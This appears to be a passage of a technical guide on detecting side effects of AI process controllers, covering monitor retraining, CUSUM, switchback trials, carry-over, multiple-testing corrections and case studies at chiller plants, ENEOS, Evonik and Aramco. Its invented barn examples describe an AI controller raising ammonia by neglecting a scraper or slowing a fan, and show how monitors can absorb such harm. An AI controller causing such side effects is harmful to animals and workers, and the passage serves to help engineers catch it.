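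Retraining the monitor on data from the new controller, the obvious remedy, can build a side effect into the monitor's baseline. Suppose the AI controller underuses the scraper, which raises ammonia by 19 per cent at every level of ventilation, and the correlation between ammonia and carbon dioxide stays at 0.95. The table shows the ammonia readings that keep the SPE within its 99 per cent limit when carbon dioxide is 820 ppm.

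| Data used to train the monitor | Ammonia without an alarm (mg/m³) |
|---|---|
| Old controller | 2.16 to 2.64 |
| Equal amounts from both controllers | 1.95 to 3.30 |
| AI controller | 2.56 to 3.14 |

Only the first monitor raises an alarm at 2.85 mg/m³. Mixing the data gives the widest range, because the range has to cover both patterns. A monitor trained only on the AI controller's data would report a fault if the farmer cleaned the floor properly again and ammonia fell to its old level of 2.4 mg/m³, even though that is an improvement.

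Engineers can avoid most of this by explaining the changes behind the first flood of alarms. They can keep the old monitor running with its alarms silenced, and compare each variable's average, spread and relationships before and after the change. The new controller was designed to use the heaters more on cold nights, so that change is expected, but someone has to investigate an unplanned increase in ammonia and decide whether it is acceptable before the new data become the monitor's new baseline. Any variable with a known harmful level should also have a fixed limit that retraining cannot change.

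Some relationships do not depend on the controller at all. In the barn, heat supplied has to equal heat lost once the temperature has settled, so the quantity

$$r = h + H - (Cq + W)(T - T_{\text{out}})$$

should be close to zero whatever the fan and heater do. If damp insulation raised the walls' heat loss $W$ from 1 to 1.2 kW per degree, an engineer who still used the old value would find an $r$ of about 2 kW when the barn was 10 °C warmer than the air outside. This check survives a change of controller without retraining. However, it cannot reveal a side effect that leaves the heat balance intact. If the AI slows the fan and ammonia builds up, $r$ stays at zero.

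### Slow effects

Fouling and corrosion develop over months, and feedback can hide them for most of that time. As deposits build up in a cooler, the controller opens the cooling-water valve further and the product leaves at the usual temperature. The heat transferred per degree of temperature difference between the two fluids is a better indicator than the product temperature. If a cooler removes 500 kW with an average difference of 20 °C when clean and needs 25 °C to remove the same heat a year later, this figure has fallen from 25 to 20 kW per degree.

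Ordinary limits detect such gradual changes late. Chiang and Braatz mention the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, as one way to detect a shift in an average. It adds up small deviations instead of judging each one separately:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here $z_t$ is the standardised reading and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. An alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$, and a matching sum covers decreases. Suppose an engineer applies this to daily averages, with $k = 0.25$ and $h = 8$, and one variable's average shifts by half a standard deviation. The CUSUM takes about 29 days to detect the shift, while an alarm set at three standard deviations takes about 155. Both give roughly one false alarm a year. These figures apply when each day's average is independent of the last, which is rarely quite true of a plant.

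Frequent retraining can make any of these methods miss a gradual change. If a cooler loses 1 per cent of its performance each month and engineers retrain the monitor monthly, an alarm set at a 5 per cent change will never sound, even though the cooler will have lost 21 per cent after two years. The monitor should therefore compare current performance with a fixed reference, such as the cooler's performance just after cleaning.

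Once the trend is clear, *OperAItor* estimates the time left before a variable reaches its limit by dividing the remaining distance by the current rate of change. A cooler at 24 kW per degree that loses 0.5 a month will reach its lower limit of 18 in about a year if the rate stays the same. A new controller may change that rate, so engineers should recalculate it after each update.

### Samples, inspections and unmeasured variables

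Product quality is often hard to measure online. As Chen and colleagues point out, quality results tend to arrive later than other measurements, so monitors seldom use them directly. Some methods instead look for combinations of ordinary measurements that are closely related to quality, but these work only while the relationship holds. In the barn, for example, ammonia estimated from carbon dioxide would still be 2.4 mg/m³ after the AI controller began to neglect the scraper, although the true concentration was 2.85 mg/m³.

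Laboratory samples can expose such errors if people take them at suitable times. A technician who always visits on weekday mornings will never sample the barn on a cold night, when the fan runs slowest. A better schedule includes some random times and others when the controller is doing something unusual. Samples should be more frequent for a while after a change of controller, because every estimate based on the old data is then in doubt.

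Inspections reveal damage that leaves little trace in the data. As with the coal-fired boilers, an AI controller might reduce the air supply to save fuel and so speed up corrosion of the tubes. If an ultrasonic gauge measures tube wall thickness to within 0.1 mm, the difference between two readings can be wrong by up to 0.2 mm. When tubes lose 0.2 mm a year, an inspector needs at least a year to be sure that they are corroding at all, and longer to tell whether the new controller has made it worse. Inspectors must measure the tubes just before the controller goes live, because they cannot take that reading afterwards.

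No statistic can detect a change that affects none of the recorded variables. Without an ammonia meter, the barn's data would still show fewer scraper runs, which is one more reason to monitor the equipment the controller operates. But an engineer would recognise the danger only if they knew that scraping matters. People also provide evidence, such as when the farmer notices the smell, a vet finds coughing cows, or a neighbour complains. If someone records and dates these observations alongside a log of controller versions and set points, engineers can later check whether the trouble began when the controller changed.

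## Telling whether the AI controller caused a change

A problem that appears after an AI controller takes over may have another cause. For example, a farmer who installs one in a barn in October will probably measure more ammonia in January, because any controller ventilates the barn less in cold weather. To isolate the AI controller's effect, engineers have to estimate how much ammonia there would have been that January under the old controller.

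### Why before and after is not enough

The two periods differ in more than weather. A refinery may switch to heavier crude oil, or the farmer may switch to a feed with more protein, which puts more nitrogen into the manure. Plants often install a new controller during a maintenance shutdown, so it starts running with clean heat exchangers. Luo and colleagues note that cleaning a chiller's heat exchanger immediately raises its efficiency, and that recalibrating the sensors can make temperature readings jump.

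Engineers also watch a new controller closely, and may repair a leaking valve that they would have overlooked a month earlier. Managers tend to buy a new controller after a period of poor performance, and many such periods end without intervention.

While preparing the sites for the AI chiller trials, engineers improved the existing rule-based controller. A comparison with the previous year would have counted the savings from those improvements as the AI's. Luo and colleagues instead compared the AI with the improved rule-based controller.

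### Adjusted baselines

An adjusted baseline is a formula, fitted to data from the old controller, that predicts a variable from conditions outside either controller's influence. Suppose the barn's daily average ammonia under the old controller followed

$$\hat a = 2.0 + 0.05\,(10 - T_{\text{out}})$$

in mg/m³, so that each degree of cold outdoors added 0.05. (The figures in this and the other barn examples are invented.) The autumn before the change averaged 8 °C, and ammonia averaged 2.1. The winter after it averaged −2 °C, and ammonia averaged 2.9. The raw increase is 0.8, but the formula predicts 2.6 for that winter under the old controller. Weather therefore explains 0.5 of the increase and leaves 0.3 for the AI controller, the feed and anything else that the formula omits.

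Adding variables to the formula does not always improve it. If the engineer includes airflow, the formula will correctly predict more ammonia whenever the fan runs slowly. But if the AI controller caused the increase by slowing the fan, including airflow hides the effect the engineer is looking for. The formula should include the weather and the number of cows, but not airflow or fan speed.

A baseline is also unreliable outside the conditions in its data, so a formula fitted between 0 and 15 °C may be badly wrong at −15 °C. A baseline is more convincing if engineers choose it before they see the results, because someone who tries enough formulas will find one that makes the controller look better than it is. The chemical company Evonik and the industrial AI supplier Imubit (2026) announced a pilot in Singapore that will establish baselines and ways of measuring performance while the AI only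 informs operators and engineers.

### Matched periods

Engineers can instead compare the two controllers only in similar conditions. In this invented example, the AI happened to run the chillers during most of the hot hours:

| Conditions | Old controller | AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | 300 hours at 200 kW | 100 hours at 180 kW |
| Hot | 100 hours at 400 kW | 300 hours at 380 kW |
| All hours | 250 kW on average | 330 kW on average |

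The AI seems to use 32 per cent more power, although it used less in both cool and hot weather. If each controller had run for equal numbers of cool and hot hours, the AI would have averaged 280 kW and the other controller 300 kW, a saving of 7 per cent.

Luo and colleagues matched hours by outdoor temperature and building load, then averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time the plant spent in it. They also used matching to study single actions. In similar weather, running two chillers used more power than running one at a load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of cooling) but less at 800 tons. Without matching, the second chiller might look wasteful at any load because it runs when demand is high.

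Matching has the same weakness as an adjusted baseline, because it can only use recorded conditions. The controller may also partly affect the measured load. If the AI supplied warmer water, the building might give up less heat, and the analysis would treat that hour as having a smaller load.

### Alternating the controllers

A switchback experiment alternates repeatedly between the old and new controllers, so that both run in the same season on the same equipment. The chiller trials switched controllers every day. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week once a fortnight.

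Strict alternation can still coincide with another regular change. If the farmer spreads fresh straw every second day, one controller will always run on those days. A better plan is to divide the trial into pairs of days and toss a coin to decide which controller goes first in each pair.

Tossing a coin to choose the AI's day in each pair also allows a simple statistical test. Suppose ammonia is higher on the AI's day in all ten pairs. If the choice of controller had no effect on ammonia, the AI's day would be equally likely to have the higher or lower reading in each pair, and the chance of it being higher in all ten would be $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.1 per cent. With only four pairs, the chance of it being higher in all four would be 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent, so a four-pair trial cannot reach the usual 5 per cent significance level, however much the AI raises ammonia.

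A trial at a cement kiln in Mokra, Czechia, used much longer blocks. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI for Industrial Decarbonisation*, AI software from Carbon Re, a spin-out of the university, lowered an index of fuel cost by 4.1 per cent in its first month. The plant then tested the software with one month on and one month off. After adjusting for fuel mix and raw material, it found that the kiln used 2.2 per cent less heat with the software on. The two figures measure different things, so both could be correct. If the test had only one month of each kind, its result depends almost entirely on those adjustments, because two blocks are too few to average out other differences between the months.

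### Carry-over

When control switches between the AI controller and the old one, each starts from the process conditions the other left. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) credits Cochran with the first formal discussion of this problem, called carry-over, in 1939. The usual remedy is to discard the data from the first part of each block. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after every handover.

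Two hours would be long enough for the gases in the barn, whose time constant is 9 minutes at 20,000 m³/h, but far too short for the manure on the floor. Suppose the AI controller underuses the scraper. The floor approaches its new state with a time constant of two days, and ammonia eventually rises by 0.45 mg/m³. The table shows how much of this increase a 24-week trial would detect.

| Block length | Discarded from each block | Share of the true effect measured | Pairs of blocks |
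|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 hours | 4% | 84 |
| 1 week | 3 days | 81% | 12 |
| 2 weeks | 1 week | 98% | 6 |

With daily switching, the floor hardly has time to change, so ammonia differs by only 0.02 mg/m³ between the controllers. The longest blocks show nearly the whole effect but leave only six comparisons. Engineers therefore need to know roughly how long an effect lasts before choosing the block length. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes estimating this duration with a series of switchback experiments.

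*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) analyzes how carry-over affects the error of a trial when the influence of past conditions fades exponentially. With a standard design, the error shrinks with the cube root of the trial's length, so halving it takes a trial eight times as long, compared with four times as long if there were no carry-over. Discarding the data from a well-chosen part of each block almost restores the rate achieved without carry-over.

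Engineers cannot tell which controller causes lasting damage by alternating between them. If boiler tubes corrode during a trial, either controller could have caused it, because both used the same tubes. Engineers would need to run two similar boilers, one under each controller, and measure both before and after. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists large carry-over, costly switching and rapidly changing systems as cases where such alternating trials, called switchbacks, may be unsuitable.

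### Correlated readings

The chiller trials recorded data every five minutes, or 288 times a day. These are not 288 independent pieces of evidence, because a plant changes little in five minutes. If neighbouring readings have a correlation $\rho$ that fades steadily with time, $n$ readings contain about as much information on the average as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.95$, a day's 288 readings are worth about seven. An engineer who treats them as independent will calculate a margin of error six times too small, and ordinary drift will look like an effect of the controller.

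A safe remedy is to average the measurements within each block and compare those averages. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) notes that a trial can produce many observations but relatively few independent assignments of the controller. Measuring ammonia every second instead of every five minutes would therefore add almost no evidence about the controller's effect.

### Small deliberate steps

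Engineers can also test an actuator directly. In the barn, they might raise the fan's airflow by 1,000 m³/h in some hours and lower it by 1,000 m³/h in others, choosing by coin toss. They would use only measurements from the second half of each hour, when the air has nearly settled. According to the gains calculated earlier, ammonia should differ by 0.3 mg/m³ between the two settings. If hourly averages scatter by 0.3 mg/m³ for other reasons, about 17 hours at each setting would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

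The AI controller must leave the fan alone during the test, or feedback will cancel the step.

Such a test measures the fan's effect, whichever controller runs it. To estimate the AI's effect, the engineer also needs to know how the AI uses the fan. If the AI delivers 2,000 m³/h less air than the old controller in the same weather, ammonia should be about 0.3 mg/m³ higher. This estimate covers the effects of small changes in the fan's airflow. The effect of a neglected scraper would need a separate test.

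### Testing hundreds of variables

If the controller has no effect on a variable, a test at the 5 per cent significance level has a 5 per cent chance of a false finding. An engineer looking for unknown side effects may test every variable. If the controller affects none of 400 variables, about $400 \times 0.05 = 20$ of them will appear to have changed. These false findings often come in groups, because one chance draught can change the readings of 30 neighbouring thermometers.

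The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent among all 400 tests, so each variable needs a p-value below $0.05/400 = 0.000125$. The p-value is the chance of seeing at least as large a difference if the controller had no effect. The correction keeps the chance of any false findings at or below 5 per cent.

False discovery rate control accepts some false findings but limits their expected share among all findings. In the method that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, the engineer sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

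$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the permitted share. The first $k$ variables count as findings. With 400 variables and $q$ at 10 per cent, the thresholds are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075 and so on. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0006 and 0.0007, and all the others are far above their thresholds. The third passes, so all three count, although the second misses its own threshold. Bonferroni would accept none of them.

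The next table adds 20 variables that the controller actually changes, each by three times the standard error of its measured difference. The figures are averages over many hypothetical trials in which the variables are independent of one another.

| Rule | Real effects found, out of 20 | False findings, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% level | 17 | 20 |
| False discovery rate, 10% | 10 | 1 |
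| Bonferroni, 5% | 4 | 0.05 |

For a first search, false discovery rate control is usually better, because an engineer can repeat the test on 11 variables and discard the false one. Bonferroni is suitable when a single false finding would be expensive, for example if it led to a unit being shut down. Both rules miss at least half the real effects in this example, so variables that the hazard study has already identified as dangerous should have a separate, shorter list, written before the trial. Otherwise, including the plant's 400 thermometers would make the test for ammonia stricter.

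### Harm that a trial can miss

A small trial can miss a harmful effect, even with a short list of variables. Suppose the AI controller raises ammonia by 0.3 mg/m³, and other factors make the difference between the two days in a pair vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 mg/m³. A trial of ten pairs would have only about a 30 per cent chance of producing a significant result. An 80 per cent chance would require about 34 pairs, or more than two months of testing.

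"No significant change" may mean only that the trial was too short. The confidence interval is more informative. If ten pairs show an average increase of 0.2 mg/m³, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.2 to 0.6, the data are consistent with anything from a slight improvement to substantial harm.

For a dangerous variable, the farmer can treat the controller as unsafe until the trial shows otherwise. He decides beforehand that an increase of up to 0.4 mg/m³ is acceptable, and approves the controller only if the whole interval lies below that limit. Here it does not, so the trial continues. This method cannot reliably detect rare accidents, because a failure that happens once in ten years has about a 2.5 per cent chance of occurring during a three-month trial.

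### Cooling at Google and in commercial buildings

Few published industrial results come from trials as careful as the ones described above. The best documented is the chiller work by Luo and colleagues, a technical paper by employees of the companies that built and tested the system. It grew out of an earlier project to cool Google's data centres, where demand was steadier and the AI had fewer constraints. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count the data-centre controller as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source on it. Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one used there, which supports calling that controller reinforcement learning but adds no measurement of its savings.

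In the two later trials, the agent's objective was to minimise the chiller plant's energy use. Besides limits on its actions, it had 24 limits on measured conditions. Over three months at each site, it saved about 9 per cent of the energy at one and 13 per cent at the other. The alternation, discarded handovers and matching make it hard to explain these savings by weather alone.

The headline savings figures have no margin of error. During the trials, engineers corrected software and loosened some limits that had proved too tight for both controllers. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low loads, so the average over a full year might be different. At one site, savings grew as the trial ran into autumn, which could reflect learning, the software corrections or the season. The agent broke its limits on 24 measured quantities about as often as the old rule-based controller did, which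 is useful evidence against side effects in those quantities.

### The distillation column at ENEOS Materials

In Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI controller moves two valves on a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. It must keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while heating the column with as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the supplier Yokogawa, reports that operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes, then entered the AI's recommendations by hand for six months before the AI took over. Rule-based limits, alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the AI off.

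Yokogawa (2022) announced that the AI had run the column for 35 days and made only products that met the specification. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* notes that the column had already met its specification most of the time, apart from brief upsets, so the contrast with earlier operation is smaller than it seems. After about a year, Yokogawa (2023) reported 40 per cent less steam than under manual control, but a footnote says this compares only with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that steam was, for example, a quarter of the column's total, the total fell by 10 per cent.

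The comparison also spans a maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement says the same AI model could stay in use afterwards and presents this as a sign of robustness. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown. The year's results may therefore combine the effects of maintenance and two versions of the controller.

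A large saving is still plausible, because waste heat directly replaces steam and most confounding changes would produce much less than a 40 per cent saving. The saving is relative to manual control, so it does not show that AI is better than another automatic controller, although the companies say that conventional methods had failed on this column. An ENEOS manager quoted by Control Global says that by 2026 the AI had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

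### Evonik's C4 plants

Evonik's system recommends settings for plants in Marl and Antwerp that process hydrocarbons with four carbon atoms, and operators decide whether to follow the recommendations. Its models, trained on more than a million simulated operating conditions, look for settings that use as little energy as possible while keeping the products within specification.

Chemical Processing reports on a paper that Evonik's researchers published in the peer-reviewed journal *Chemical Engineering & Technology* in October 2026. Daily steam use for distilling 1-butene fell by an average of 6 per cent after operators received a dashboard with the recommendations in late 2024. The article describes the dashboard as "associated with" the reduction, which is appropriately cautious for a before-and-after result.

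In its own magazine, Evonik reports a reduction of about 6 per cent in specific steam consumption, meaning steam per tonne of product. This measure accounts for changes in output, whereas daily steam use will probably fall if a plant makes 5 per cent less product, even if nobody changes how the column runs. The company also claims a reduction of more than 8.8 per cent in carbon dioxide and hopes for long-term savings of 9 to 18 per cent.

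A dashboard works partly by getting operators to pay attention, so the effect of that attention is not simply bias. But a screen showing steam use without AI recommendations might have achieved some of the same saving. Evonik could test this by switching between the two screens at random, in blocks of about a week, although operators might remember advice from one block during the next.

### Aramco's gas plant at Fadhili

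Yokogawa (2025) describes several AI agents that directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. In this process, an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and steam then heats the solution to release the gases. The agents trained on a simulator, and the plant's existing control system retains its safety functions. Yokogawa reports that amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent and power use by about 5 per cent, with fewer manual interventions.

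The company calls these initial results and says a detailed evaluation is under way. It gives no baseline, trial period or method of comparison, though it does say the savings came despite changes in ambient conditions. "Amine usage" could mean the amount circulated or the amount the plant has to replace. The figures make the evaluation worth waiting for, but they are a poor basis for predicting savings elsewhere. Engineer Live's *AI agency* also reports less amine degradation and lower maintenance needs, but gives no measurements.

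### Variables without published figures

These accounts concentrate on what the controllers were meant to improve. An engineer looking for side effects would also ask about the following:

| Installation | Published results cover | An important quantity without figures | Reason to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial chillers | Plant energy, limits on measured conditions | Energy used by the buildings' fans | Warmer chilled water can make the fans work harder |
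| Mokra | Fuel cost, heat, carbon dioxide, clinker quality | Nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide | Both depend on the kiln's temperature and air |
| ENEOS Materials | Liquid level, steam, carbon dioxide, product within specification | Valve travel | More frequent movements wear valves |
| Evonik | Steam, carbon dioxide, product within specification | Distance from the quality limits | A smaller margin saves steam but leaves less room for upsets |
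| Fadhili | Amine, steam, power | Hydrogen sulphide in the treated gas; corrosion | If less amine circulates, each litre has to carry more acid gas |

A figure's absence from a press release is not evidence of harm, or that the quantity stayed the same. Aramco has good reason to measure the purity of its gas, but a press release would seldom include the result. The plants may already have the records needed to check whether such quantities changed. At Fadhili, for example, engineers could compare the amount of iron dissolved in the amine, a common sign of corrosion, before and after the change in control, adjusting for gas flow and composition.
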